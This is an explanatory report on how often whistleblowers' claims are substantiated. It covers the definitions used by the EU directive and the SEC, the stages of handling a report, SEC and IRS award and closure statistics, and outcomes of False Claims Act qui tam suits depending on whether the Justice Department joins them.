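# How Often Whistleblowers' Claims Are Substantiated: Evidence from Regulatory Programs

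## What it means for a report to be substantiated

A whistleblower is a person, most often an employee, who is in a position to see wrongdoing and reports it to someone with the power to act on it. Insiders tend to discover misconduct earlier than inspectors do, which is why many governments protect people who report and some pay them. Regulators, courts and employers receive tens of thousands of reports a year. An investigating body substantiates a report when it confirms all or part of it, and a substantiation rate is the share of a stated set of reports that the body confirms. Published rates run from under 1% to nearly half. Much of that spread reflects differences in what each program counts, so the rates are easier to interpret with some knowledge of how a report is handled from receipt to closure.

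### Who counts as a whistleblower

*Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of the law and the research, follows Near and Miceli (1985) in defining a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organization who discloses "unlawful, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to people who may be able to do something about them. According to *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, the European Court of Human Rights' guide to its case law on free expression, international and European law both lack a settled definition, and the court has declined to write one.

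Each program therefore sets its own rules about whom it covers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards of protection for member states, covers people who learned of a breach through their work, including civil servants, contractors, shareholders, unpaid trainees, former staff and job applicants. It excludes ordinary complainants and bystanders, on the reasoning that people who do not depend on the accused for work do not need protection from retaliation.

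The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines whistleblowers more broadly than the EU directive does. Under the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a whistleblower is anyone who voluntarily gives the agency original information in writing about a possible breach of securities law. The person need not work for the company, and a fresh analysis of public documents can count as original information. A hobbyist who works out from published accounts that a company is inventing its revenue meets the SEC's definition but not the directive's. Tips to the SEC therefore come from both insiders and outsiders, and a substantiation rate for those tips covers the two groups combined.

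### The tip and the retaliation complaint

Programs also judge two different kinds of claims: tips, in which a person tells an authority that someone else has broken a rule or created a danger, and retaliation complaints, in which a person claims to have been punished for reporting.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) receives both reports of safety hazards and complaints of retaliation. In its manual for whistleblower investigators, OSHA separates them with the example of a roofer who reports a lack of fall protection and whose employer then suspends her. The agency uses "whistleblower complaint" to mean her complaint about the suspension. Her report about the roof is a separate matter, and investigators who come across a safety hazard must refer it to the appropriate office.

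OSHA applies a different test on each track. For the roof, its *Field Operations Manual* normally calls for an inspection if a current employee or an employees' representative has signed a written complaint, and if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a violation exposes workers to physical harm or that someone is in imminent danger. For the suspension, the investigator looks for four elements: the employee did something the law protects, such as reporting a hazard; the employer knew or suspected it; the employer took action against her; and her protected activity caused that action. The roofer generally needs only a reasonable, good-faith belief that the roof lacked fall protection, whether or not it did.

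She can therefore win her case even if she was wrong about the roof. She can also lose it despite being right, for instance because the manager who suspended her had never heard of her report. (Under the manual's one exception, a commercial driver who refuses a trip because he believes it would break a vehicle safety rule is protected only if the trip really would have broken it.) When OSHA issues a merit finding, it formally concludes that there is reasonable cause to believe the employer unlawfully retaliated against the speaker, without deciding whether the original tip was true.

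### The route of a report

The names of the stages vary, but most reports that complete the process pass through the same six: receipt, a check of jurisdiction, a check for enough detail, an investigation, a finding, and a sanction or remedy.

When a report arrives, staff log it without judging its merits, and a public authority under the EU directive normally has seven days to acknowledge it. Agencies start counting at this stage, but one submission can count as several claims. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, generally assigns a separate claim number to each taxpayer a whistleblower names. In the year to September 2024, 5,660 submissions became 14,926 claims, according to the IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A few prolific senders can also distort the count. Two people submitted about 12,000 of the SEC's roughly 27,000 tips, according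 to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Intake staff then check whether the report falls within the body's statute or mandate, without judging whether it is true. The SEC cannot act on matters outside securities law, though it may refer them to another agency. The World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency, which investigates fraud and corruption in Bank-financed projects, takes up complaints about five "sanctionable practices" and redirects the rest.

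The bodies differ most in how they check for detail. At the SEC, staff of the Office of Market Intelligence read each tip and send on those that seem specific, credible and timely. It helps if the sender identifies the people involved, describes particular transactions or points to non-public documents. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) receives and screens disclosures from US federal employees. According to OSC's *What Happens When an Employee Files a Disclosure Claim?*, staff interview the employee by telephone and assess whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information reveals wrongdoing, which OSC takes to mean a significant probability. Speculation and unsupported second-hand accounts are not enough. The U.S. Code (2023) gives the Special Counsel 45 days to decide.

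Some bodies screen complaints on other criteria, in addition to credibility or instead of it. The World Bank's investigators also weigh the seriousness of the allegation, the damage to development and the money at stake, so a believable complaint about a small contract may be screened out. When OSHA screens a retaliation complaint, it asks only whether the allegations, if true, would raise an inference of retaliation.

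Who investigates depends on the program. SEC enforcement staff and the World Bank's unit investigate reports themselves. OSC has no legal power to investigate disclosures, so it refers them to the head of the agency where the alleged wrongdoing took place, who must investigate and report back within 60 days unless OSC grants an extension. OSC does not choose who inside the agency investigates. The accused agency is in effect investigating itself, which matters when interpreting OSC's results.

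The amount of evidence required for a finding also varies, so the same facts could meet one program's test and fail another's. The World Bank's investigators substantiate an allegation if it is more likely than not that the misconduct occurred, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal court. OSHA's reasonable-cause test is somewhat lower still, because it applies before any hearing and does not require the investigator to resolve every conflict between witnesses. In OSC's cases, the agency makes the finding, and the Special Counsel then reviews whether it appears "reasonable", meaning credible, consistent and complete.

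A sanction or remedy, if there is one, comes last. The World Bank sends its reports to national authorities when the evidence suggests a breach of national law. In some OSHA cases, government lawyers must decide whether to sue. The SEC pays a whistleblower only when the information leads to a successful action with penalties above $1 million. At the IRS, 44 of the claims that closed in fiscal 2024 had led to tax adjustments attributable to the whistleblower, but the agency never collected the money and so paid no award. Counting successes only at this stage misses reports that investigators had already confirmed.

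### Five ways to fail

A report may go unsubstantiated for any of five reasons, only two of which imply that it is untrue.

A report may be unsubstantiated because the reporter lied. EU law does not protect people who knowingly report wrong or misleading information, and Bigus and Momsen point out that they can be held responsible for the damage under German criminal law.

The reporter may also have made an honest mistake. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021) concerned a doctor who noticed that more and more patients were dying after receiving morphine. He suspected active euthanasia and reported the acting chief medical officer to the public prosecutor. Investigators found the suspicion unfounded, according to a case summary by the law firm Buse. The prosecutors also investigated the doctor for raising a false suspicion, but closed that inquiry too.

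Some reports are accurate but describe lawful conduct. For example, an employee may reveal that a lender steers confused customers into ruinous but legal loans. Near and Miceli's definition covers this employee, and the human rights court accepts that legal but "reprehensible" conduct can justify a disclosure. But an agency that enforces rules would find no violation. The EU directive covers some of these cases by treating acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as breaches, even if they appear lawful.

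Other reports are accurate but reach the wrong office, as when a worker tells a securities regulator about contaminated food. EU member states must ensure that an authority without the power to act on a report forwards it to one with that power. The first authority may then count the report as closed while the second counts it as new.

The last group consists of reports that programs have not resolved because they lack enough evidence or staff. World Bank investigators call an allegation "unfounded" if it has no basis in fact, and "unsubstantiated" if the evidence was insufficient to prove or disprove it. Many programs publish no such distinction, and readers easily mistake "unsubstantiated" for "unfounded."

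The IRS denies many whistleblower claims without finding them false. Its Whistleblower Office closed 13,221 claims in fiscal 2024 and paid 700 of them. It denied 1,451 because it lacked the resources to pursue them and another 613 because the legal deadline for assessing the tax had passed or was too close, though it described both groups as containing "valid and legitimate issues". Together, those two groups were almost three times as large as the group it paid. Only 128 claims closed because an examination led to no change in the tax, or to no change on the whistleblower's point. The largest category, "no actionable issue", had 9,651 claims. It doesn't separate lies, honest mistakes and lawful tax schemes from vague but accurate reports, so those claims can't be assumed to be all false or mostly true.

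### Why the law protects people who turn out to be wrong

Legal protection for whistleblowers depends on reasonable belief. The EU directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe, given the circumstances and what they knew at the time, that the information they reported was true. They keep that protection if they made an honest mistake, and their motives are irrelevant. US law likewise protects a federal employee who discloses information that the employee "reasonably believes" is evidence of wrongdoing.

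One argument for this rule is that a bookkeeper may notice a strange invoice but cannot order a bank to hand over its records, whereas an authority often can. If protection depended on being right, a bookkeeper with doubts would have to gather proof herself, at some risk, or keep quiet. The EU's legislators also wanted reports of breaches that were very likely but had not yet happened, for which full proof may not exist. They therefore extended protection to people who offer no positive evidence but raise reasonable suspicions, while excluding unsubstantiated rumor and hearsay. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2001. According to Bigus and Momsen, it limited the consequences an employee can face at work for reporting to the authorities, even with wrong information, because the public interest in transparency and effective criminal justice outweighed the employer's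 interest in loyalty.

Reasonable belief does not always protect a whistleblower. The clinic dismissed the doctor in Liechtenstein without notice, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of his right to free expression. The judges accepted that he had acted in good faith but found that he had not checked his suspicion as far as the circumstances allowed. Under the court's general approach, whistleblowers cannot lose protection solely because their information later proves inaccurate, provided they tried to verify it before going public. Unlike the EU directive, the court also considers motive, including any personal grievance against the employer.

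According to Bigus and Momsen, economic theory suggests that stronger protection may also draw in claims without merit. The law also lowers substantiation rates directly, because it encourages people to report on reasonable suspicion, while investigators confirm only what meets a higher standard, such as more likely than not. Some gap between reports and findings is therefore an expected result of the law's design. A program that protected only people who proved to be right would probably confirm a larger share of its reports, but less wrongdoing would be reported.

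### Three rates from one set of reports

Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports in a year. It finds that 400 are outside its remit and that 300 more contain too little information to pursue. It investigates the remaining 300 and confirms 120. The office could accurately publish a substantiation rate of 12% (of reports received), 20% (of the 600 reports in scope) or 40% (of reports investigated).

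Suppose a second office receives the same reports but has fewer investigators. It examines only the 150 most promising reports and confirms 90 of them.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In scope | 600 | 600 |
| Investigated | 300 | 150 |
| Confirmed | 120 | 90 |
| Confirmed, as a share of those received | 12% | 9% |
| Confirmed, as a share of those in scope | 20% | 15% |
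| Confirmed, as a share of those investigated | 40% | 60% |

The people who report to the second office seem more reliable than those who report to the first if we judge by the last row, and less reliable if we judge by the two rows above it. But both offices received the same reports from the same people. The offices differ only in how they screen the reports.

Even the rate for investigated reports gives only a rough idea of how many were true. Suppose that of the 180 reports the first office investigated and did not confirm, it disproved 60 and could not decide 120. If all its conclusions are correct, then between 120 and 240 of the 300 investigated reports were true, or 40% to 80%. The office knows very little about the 700 reports it never investigated. Investigators also make mistakes, so the gap between the published rate and the share of reports that are true also depends on the program's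 sensitivity (how often it confirms a true report) and specificity (how often it declines to confirm an untrue one).

The question for every program with a published figure is therefore which of its rates, if any, shows how often whistleblowers are right.

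## Tips to the SEC and the IRS: why awards are not a measure of truth

The SEC and the IRS both pay people whose information helps them recover money, and both publish how many awards they make. The number of SEC awards is far below 1% of the number of tips, but this figure doesn't measure how many tips were true, because the SEC pays only for tips that contribute to a successful case. Its rules give it several grounds for denying an award to someone whose tip was completely accurate.

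### From a tip to an award

Suppose an accountant at a listed company notices that her employer is recording sales that never took place and reports it to the SEC. If her tip passes intake screening, investigators may open a new case or use the information in an existing one. Many investigations end without charges.

If the SEC brings a successful case and the sanctions exceed the program's $1 million threshold, it posts a notice of the "covered action" online. Whistleblowers then have 90 calendar days to apply for an award, according to the SEC's web page *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Staff review the applications and make preliminary determinations recommending an award or a denial. The Commission, the agency's governing body, then issues a final order.

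An award is between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects, and the SEC can collect much less than the defendant owes. In one case from fiscal 2025, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified key witnesses and helped prepare subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but made no payment, because it had collected nothing by then.

The size of an award is also a poor guide to the tip's accuracy. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A participant's award may therefore be reduced even if they knew more about the misconduct than anyone else.

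### The ratios for fiscal 2025

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 individuals in 31 covered actions and issued final denials to 275 individuals. Staff also made 82 preliminary determinations in favor of an award and 114 against.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Award recipients, as a share of all tips | 48 / 27,000 | 0.18% |
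| Award recipients, as a share of tips from everyone but the two most prolific filers | 48 / 15,000 | 0.32% |
| Award recipients, as a share of everyone who received an award or a final denial | 48 / 323 | 15% |
| Recommendations to grant, as a share of preliminary determinations | 82 / 196 | 42% |

The 42% figure leaves out another 198 claims, which staff handled through a shortened procedure called a preliminary summary disposition. If all of those were denials, the share drops to 21%.

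The first two ratios differ because two people sent about 12,000 of the year's tips, an average of roughly 16 a day each. The SEC's report does not describe the content of these tips, so they could be repetitive, mistaken or partly right. Whatever they contain, they come from only two people, and an average that includes them describes everyone else poorly.

The same two people have also distorted the trend in tips. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, reports that they sent about 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and 14,000 in fiscal 2024, while everyone else sent about 11,000 in each year. They therefore account for all of the growth in the total, from about 18,000 to about 25,000. In fiscal 2025 the total rose by only about 8%, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, to about 15,000.

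Most of the remaining tips probably don't resemble the accountant's, either. Whistleblowers choose a category when they submit a tip, and only 11% chose corporate disclosures and financials, where a report of invented sales would belong. Market manipulation (28%) and offering fraud (27%), which is fraud in the sale of investments, were far more common, and an outside investor can suspect either without seeing any internal documents.

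### Why a true tip may earn nothing

Dividing one year's awards by the same year's tips compares two different groups. An investigation, a court case, the 90-day application window and the SEC's review all come between a tip and an award, so the people who received awards in fiscal 2025 had mostly sent their tips years before. Payment can take even longer. The SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times what it awarded that year, so much of the money must have come from earlier awards. *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, estimates the probable awards still pending at $218 million to $654 million. These are 10% and 30% of about $2.2 billion, so the range reflects uncertainty about the percentage the SEC will choose.

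The $1 million threshold excludes another group of true tips from the award count. If a broker steals $400,000 from a dozen retired clients and a colleague reports it, the SEC may well stop the theft and recover the money. The colleague would get no award unless penalties pushed the total sanctions above $1 million.

The accountant's tip could clear that threshold and still not earn her an award. If she writes to the SEC only after its staff have questioned her about the sales, her information isn't voluntary. If she repeats what she read in a newspaper, it isn't original. If her tip never reached the enforcement staff, or they didn't use it because they already knew, it didn't lead to the case. If she told someone else but never the SEC, she didn't submit her information as the law requires. The SEC denies awards for all of these reasons, and she could be right about the sales in every one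 of these situations.

Even a tip that the SEC finds useful may not qualify for an award. National Law Review's *Recent SEC Whistleblower Award Denial Unnecessarily Risks Agency's Ability* criticized the agency for denying an award to a whistleblower who had provided information about hidden assets. Such information helps the SEC collect from people it has already shown to have broken the law, but it does not help establish the violation, and the SEC ruled the whistleblower ineligible.

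The 15% ratio is especially easy to misread because people can apply for an award only after the SEC has succeeded in a case. All 275 people who received final denials had therefore applied for awards in cases that produced sanctions. The SEC had to decide whether they had contributed and met the program's rules, which did not require it to decide whether their tips were true.

This also applies to the five claimants whom the SEC barred from the program in fiscal 2025. The SEC can bar anyone who files three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case in question. Someone whose tips were all accurate could still be barred for claiming awards in unrelated cases, so the five bars are weak evidence on whether rewards attract false tips.

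A granted award is much better evidence. The SEC must have used the information in a case that it won or settled, so the tip was very probably right on at least one important point. Awards have high specificity, because an untrue tip will almost never earn one, but their sensitivity is unknown and probably very low. The number of awards is best treated as a minimum for the number of true tips, and it is so small that it fits almost any level of accuracy. The SEC could have made 48 awards whether 10% or 60% of the 15,000 tips from ordinary filers were true.

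### Whether awards follow policy or truth

The SEC's ratios have changed a great deal, which suggests that they don't measure how often tips are true. Thousands of people who have never met are unlikely to become much more or less accurate, as a group, from one year to the next.

The SEC awarded about $600 million in fiscal 2023, $255 million in fiscal 2024 and $60 million in fiscal 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. Yet the number of recipients hardly changed between fiscal 2024, when it was 47 according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and fiscal 2025, when it was 48. The total fell in fiscal 2025 because there were no very large awards that year. In the summer of 2024, the SEC had awarded $98 million in one action and $37 million to one person in another, together more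 than half of that fiscal year's total. Awards are a percentage of what the SEC collects, so the annual total depends heavily on whether one or two rich defendants paid that year.

The share of award claims that the SEC grants has been just as unstable. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) calculated that denials made up roughly 58% of the SEC's award orders in 2022 and 75% in 2023, which leaves about 42% and 25% granted. By Whistleblower Network News' count, the SEC granted 34.5% in 2024 and 15.6% in 2025. The two sources may count differently, since one order can cover several people, but that is unlikely to explain swings of this size. The number of recipients was level between 2024 and 2025, so the fall in 2025 must have come almost entirely from more denials.

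The rise has two main explanations. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, who now represents whistleblowers, attributed the 275 denials to the SEC clearing a backlog of claims without merit. Troutman Pepper Locke suggested that the agency's current leadership is more conservative about awards and applies the eligibility rules more strictly, perhaps partly to discourage frivolous and duplicate claims. Both may be correct. Either way, the ratio more than halved because of how the SEC handled applications, and tips need not have become less accurate.

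In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 award claims that it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. A government shutdown closed most of the agency for part of that quarter. In April, the SEC awarded more than $50 million to one person who had provided "significant information" early in an investigation of a company that misled investors about one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). That award was almost as large as the total for all of fiscal 2025.

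By August the SEC had awarded about $88 million to 25 people, by Whistleblower Network News' count. Three of them received nearly 90% of the money, and 14 of the awards were below $500,000. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, gives a final total of 65 awards worth more than $158 million. If the two counts are comparable, the SEC made more than half of the year's awards in the final weeks. The grant rate is a poor measure of truth because it rose from zero in the autumn of 2025 to an unusually high level by the following September, and whistleblowers' reliability is unlikely to have changed that much.

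Awards and enforcement also moved in opposite directions in fiscal 2026. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions, which SEC (2026) divides into 235 standalone cases and 113 follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people from the industry. The law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) described the total as a continued decline and noted that the agency's enforcement leaders do not measure success by counting cases. Awards rose in the same year because they came from older cases. They may fall in a few years, because fewer cases now will leave the SEC with fewer covered actions from which to pay awards, however good the current tips are.

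### The IRS and its reasons for closing claims

The IRS also pays whistleblowers a share of what it collects, but its annual reports, unlike the SEC's, count closed claims by reason. Under its award rules, which differ somewhat from the SEC's, the IRS generally must pay 15% to 30% of the proceeds if the whistleblower's information contributed substantially to the result, the amount in dispute exceeds $2 million and, for individual taxpayers, the taxpayer's income exceeds $200,000. Below those thresholds it may still pay an award at its discretion, so a true report of a small tax fraud has some chance of a reward.

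Awards from the IRS are at least as slow as the SEC's. The agency cannot pay until the taxpayer has used up every appeal and can no longer claim a refund, generally several years after the whistleblower files a claim. In its fiscal 2024 report, the IRS Whistleblower Office was still waiting to collect "several billion dollars" connected with whistleblowers' claims. It had collected $7.37 billion on such claims since 2007, and the IRS says the total had passed $8 billion by July 2026.

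Here too, the number and value of awards moved in opposite directions between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024. The number fell from 121 to 105, while the value rose by 39%, to $123.5 million.

One IRS submission or award can cover many claims, so the choice of unit matters more for the IRS than for the SEC. In fiscal 2024, the IRS made 105 awards covering 700 claims. The awards equaled 1.9% of that year's submissions, and the paid claims equaled 4.7% of that year's new claims. In the most recent counts by reason, also for fiscal 2024, the 13,221 closed claims break down as follows.

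| Reason for closing the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No actionable issue | 9,651 | 73.0% |
| Too few resources to pursue it | 1,451 | 11.0% |
| IRS paid an award | 700 | 5.3% |
| Too little time left to assess the tax | 613 | 4.6% |
| Examination led to no relevant change | 128 | 1.0% |
| IRS adjusted the tax but collected nothing | 44 | 0.3% |
| All other reasons | 634 | 4.8% |

The IRS paid on 5.3% of these claims. About four times as many (2,808, or 21%) had at least apparent merit, counting the paid claims, the 44 on which the IRS never collected, and those it dropped for lack of resources or time.

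The figure rises from 5% to 85% if we count only those of the year's closed claims that the IRS pursued to a result. It adjusted the tax because of the whistleblower's information in 744 cases (the 700 it paid and the 44 it could not collect on) and found nothing to change in 128. The 85% overstates how often whistleblowers are right, because the IRS chooses the most promising claims to examine and because a few well-informed people can account for many claims (the average award covered nearly seven). Some of the 634 claims closed for other reasons might also belong in the comparison.

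The true share depends mostly on the 9,651 unsorted claims with "no actionable issue". Prolific filers are a problem here too. The IRS Whistleblower Office says some people have submitted hundreds of claims drawn entirely from public information, but it did not break these down by outcome.

Staffing affects the share of IRS claims that earn awards. If the agency hired enough examiners to pursue every claim it now denies for lack of resources, that share would probably rise over the following years, even if the same people reported the same information.

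### What the agencies do not publish

The SEC's annual report for fiscal 2025 gives the number of tips and the number of awards, but almost nothing about the steps in between. The most useful missing number is how many tips lead to an investigation. The report does not include the number of tips that staff passed to investigators, the number that investigators confirmed, or the number that contributed to cases with sanctions of $1 million or less. It also does not separate insiders from outsiders or sort the 275 denials by reason. Sorting the denials would at least distinguish people who were too late from people whose tips had no connection with the case.

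Other SEC figures allow a rough estimate of how many tips could have led to an investigation. The agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025 and closed 1,095 investigations without taking action, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Adding the 235 standalone cases it filed in fiscal 2026 suggests that the SEC finishes roughly 1,300 investigations a year. If each began with a single report, about 2.5% of reports would have received their own investigation.

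This estimate is crude, partly because it combines two fiscal years. Investigators sometimes find leads without an outside report, which would make the real share lower, and several people may report the same fraud, which would make it higher. But the number of investigators sets the limit, which would be about the same even if every tip the SEC received were true.

An audit could get around this limit by drawing a random sample of tips, including those staff had set aside at intake, and investigating each far enough to decide whether it was true. Even a few hundred tips would give a usable estimate, provided the auditors recorded "could not tell" separately from "untrue" and counted the most prolific filers separately from everyone else. The SEC's report contains no such audit. The IRS's closure reasons are more informative, but they depend on what its staff had the time and legal authority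 to pursue.

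## False Claims Act suits: what happens when the government joins or declines

People who send tips to the SEC or the IRS have to wait for the agency to act. Under the False Claims Act, a Civil War law that Congress strengthened in 1986, a whistleblower can instead sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it. Lawyers call this person a relator and the lawsuit a qui tam suit. If the suit recovers money, the relator keeps a share.

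Qui tam suits leave better records than tips do, because each one has a court docket and the Justice Department tracks how it ends. The department also decides whether to take over each suit. About 90% of the suits it joins bring in money, compared with about 10% of those it declines. The department has reasons other than weak claims for declining suits, though critics of the law conclude that most declined suits are baseless.

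### The course of a suit

Suppose a billing clerk at a hospital chain discovers that her employer charges Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, for scans it never performed. Her lawyer files a complaint under seal, which hides it from the public and the hospital, and gives the government a copy. The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join the suit, though judges often grant extensions. In *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, the Stanford law professor David Engstrom (2013) reviewed 138 suits over defense contracts that the department decided on between 2007 and 2010. The decision took an average of 21 months under President Bush and 24 under President Obama.

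The Justice Department can intervene in a whistleblower's False Claims Act suit, which gives it primary responsibility for the case and leaves the whistleblower with 15% to 25% of any recovery. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone for 25% to 30%. Congress set the higher share to encourage whistleblowers to pursue cases the government declines. The department can also settle with the defendant over the whistleblower's objections or have the suit dismissed, and the whistleblower generally needs its consent to settle or withdraw.

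The Justice Department has rarely used its power to dismiss whistleblowers' suits. Engstrom found no dismissals of this kind in a random sample of 460 suits, and a search of more than 4,000 dockets found only 30. Nearly all of those 30 involved a legal bar or classified information, not a judgment that the whistleblower was wrong. According to Mayrell's series *Digging Into FCA Stats*, the department announced in a January 2018 memo that it intended to dismiss the weakest suits.

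In about 60% of the declined suits in Engstrom's sample, the relator withdrew without further litigation. In 312 of roughly 4,000 suits, the relator withdrew before the decision, nearly always after the department had told them it would decline. The remaining suits end in a settlement, a judgment or a dismissal by the court.

### Screening before a suit is counted

Anyone can send the SEC a tip, but federal courts generally require a relator to have a lawyer, because the claim belongs to the government. Many of these lawyers are paid only if the case succeeds, so they have good reason to turn away people with weak evidence. *Private Enforcement's Pathways* (Engstrom, 2014) quotes congressional testimony that relators and their lawyers screen cases, interview witnesses and organize the evidence before they file.

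This screening also removes true claims. Suppose the clerk's evidence concerned a single false bill for $20,000. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim, but her share would still be less than $30,000, and her lawyer would take part of that. Few lawyers would spend years on such a case. Her employer might also learn that she filed the complaint, because the court normally unseals it even if she withdraws it.

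A court may also dismiss a suit whose allegations are accurate, because the law limits who can sue. If two clerks discover the same false bills, only the first to file can sue. Relators generally cannot sue over fraud that the press or a government report has already revealed, unless they have independent knowledge of it.

Nobody publishes how many people lawyers turn away, so the effect of this screening is unknown. But relators filed only 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, while the SEC received about 27,000 tips. The success rate of qui tam suits is therefore more comparable to the share of investigated reports that an agency confirms than to the share of all reports that it confirms.

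### Outcomes by path

Engstrom's 2013 study is the most detailed account of how these suits end. He used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a list of more than 4,000 unsealed suits filed between 1986 and 2011, and used a program to collect information from their electronic dockets. He read the case files for a random sample and coded them by hand, and he interviewed about two dozen lawyers and officials.

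The Justice Department joined roughly a quarter of the suits. Money was recovered in 90% of the suits it joined and 10% of those it declined, a gap that had stayed about the same since 1986. In the data used for the statistical models, the department had joined 28% of the suits. At those recovery rates, about 32% of all suits would have brought in money.

That figure may be somewhat high because Engstrom could not include about 3,000 suits still under seal, and he thought the department had probably joined a smaller share of those. His definitions also widen the gap slightly. When a suit ended before the department formally decided whether to join, he counted it as joined if it settled and as declined if the relator withdrew it.

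More recent figures come from lawyers at Kramer Levin, a firm that defends companies. Mayrell obtained the Justice Department's records of unsealed cases resolved between January 2009 and June 2020.

| Suits resolved in | Joined by the department | All suits ending with no payment | Declined suits ending with no payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2010 | 20% | 76% | 91% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 25% | 64% | 85% |
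| First half of fiscal 2020 | 30% | 61% | 81% |

The share of suits that ended with no payment fell by 15 percentage points. About half of the fall came from the Justice Department joining more suits. If it had joined 30% of suits in 2010, at that year's success rates, about 68% of all suits would have ended with no payment. Most of the rest came from relators winning more often when they continued alone. The share of declined suits that brought in money roughly doubled, from 9% to 19%, but these suits were still far more likely to fail than those the department joined.

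*What New Data On FCA Enforcement Tells Us* (Mayrell, Windom and Friedman, 2022) extends the figures to September 2021. The department joined 28% of suits in the first year of the first Trump administration, 41% in its last year, and 36% in the first eight months of the Biden administration. These rates are higher than those in the table partly because they leave out suits that relators withdrew before the department decided. The department recovered money in 91% to 98% of the suits it joined. In most years, 86% to 91% of the suits it declined recovered nothing.

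Kramer Levin's 2022 article advises companies to put "significant resources" into persuading the department to decline, and a defense firm can profit from that advice. But the article's figures come from the department's records and agree closely with Engstrom's, so the firm's financial interest probably affects the advice more than the numbers.

### The bias from counting only resolved cases

Both Kramer Levin analyses leave out pending cases, which is a bigger problem. Suppose the department joins 30 of the 100 suits that relators file in one year. Three years later, 24 of the joined suits have ended, but only 36 of the 70 declined suits have. Counting only the 60 resolved suits would put the share joined at 40%, although the true figure is 30%.

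Mayrell and colleagues warn that this may explain some of the rise they report, because joined suits tend to end somewhat sooner. The median time from filing to resolution also rose from 2.8 to 3.3 years over the period they studied, so the later figures may be missing more of the slowest suits.

The same bias could account for some of the fall in the share of all suits that ended with no payment, since too many joined suits in the sample would make relators look more successful. It can't explain the improvement among declined suits, which Mayrell counted separately. But timing also affects that count, because a suit dropped soon after the department declines counts as a failure almost at once, while one that goes to trial may not be counted for many years.

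A better method would follow every suit filed in a given year until all of them had ended, though some suits filed in 2025 may still be in court in the late 2030s.

### Stronger cases or stronger backing

The gap between joined and declined suits has two main explanations. One is that the department studies the evidence and joins the stronger cases. The other is that its support helps cases succeed.

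Some federal judges have accepted the first explanation. In 2011, an appeals court considered a suit in which the department had joined the claims against seven defendants but not those against more than 400 others. The court wrote that the remaining claims "presumably lacked merit". If judges reason this way, the department's decision to decline can itself help defeat a suit.

To test whether the department can recognize strong cases, Engstrom used a 1994 ruling that applied only in the Ninth Circuit, the group of western states under one federal appeals court. The ruling limited the department's power to block private settlements in suits it had not joined. This gave the department a new reason to join suits there, whatever their strength, and its chance of joining rose by about 14 percentage points.

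If the Justice Department had been picking the best suits, joining more suits would mean taking weaker ones, and the average recovery in joined suits would fall relative to declined ones. If it had been choosing at random, the additional suits would have been about as valuable as those it was already joining. Engstrom found a relative fall of about $29 million and concluded that the department has some ability to judge merit.

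This evidence is suggestive but fragile. The average recovery across all the suits in his data was about $6 million, so a few very large cases could produce a change of $29 million. When Engstrom repeated the analysis with logarithms, which reduce the influence of such cases, the result was no longer statistically significant.

He found clearer evidence that the department considers more than a suit's merit when deciding whether to join. The table shows how several factors changed the probability that it would join, with the other factors in his model held constant.

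| Factor | Change in the probability of joining |
|---|---|
| Relator's law firm had filed at least ten earlier suits | +9 points |
| Relator had filed at least one earlier suit | −10 points |
| Defendant was a Fortune 100 company | −7 points |
| Defendant was one of the 50 largest defense contractors | −8 points |
| One more active joined case per lawyer in the department's fraud section | −11 points |

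The change in the last row is extreme, since the number of joined cases per lawyer never rose much above one. But the result implies that the department will decline some suits in a busy year that it would join in a quiet one.

The figures for large companies are harder to interpret. Their money may attract weaker suits, although Engstrom doubted that this fully explained the figures. Large companies can also afford a stronger defense, they may have political influence, and the government may depend on them too heavily to stop doing business with them. The department would be less likely to join the billing clerk's suit if she worked for one of the country's largest companies, even if her evidence was just as good.

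The department's concentration on cases from experienced law firms could reflect merit, since the best firms can choose the best cases. The department could also prefer to work with lawyers it knows. Engstrom was troubled that a department with too few lawyers was concentrating on cases whose relators needed its help least.

The department's backing also helps a relator's case. Its lawyers can get records directly from the agency that paid the false claims and can call on the FBI. A relator proceeding alone must request documents through the court and may never see what the department found. Companies also fear debarment, a ban on government business that could ruin a hospital or defense contractor. A relator cannot threaten debarment without the government.

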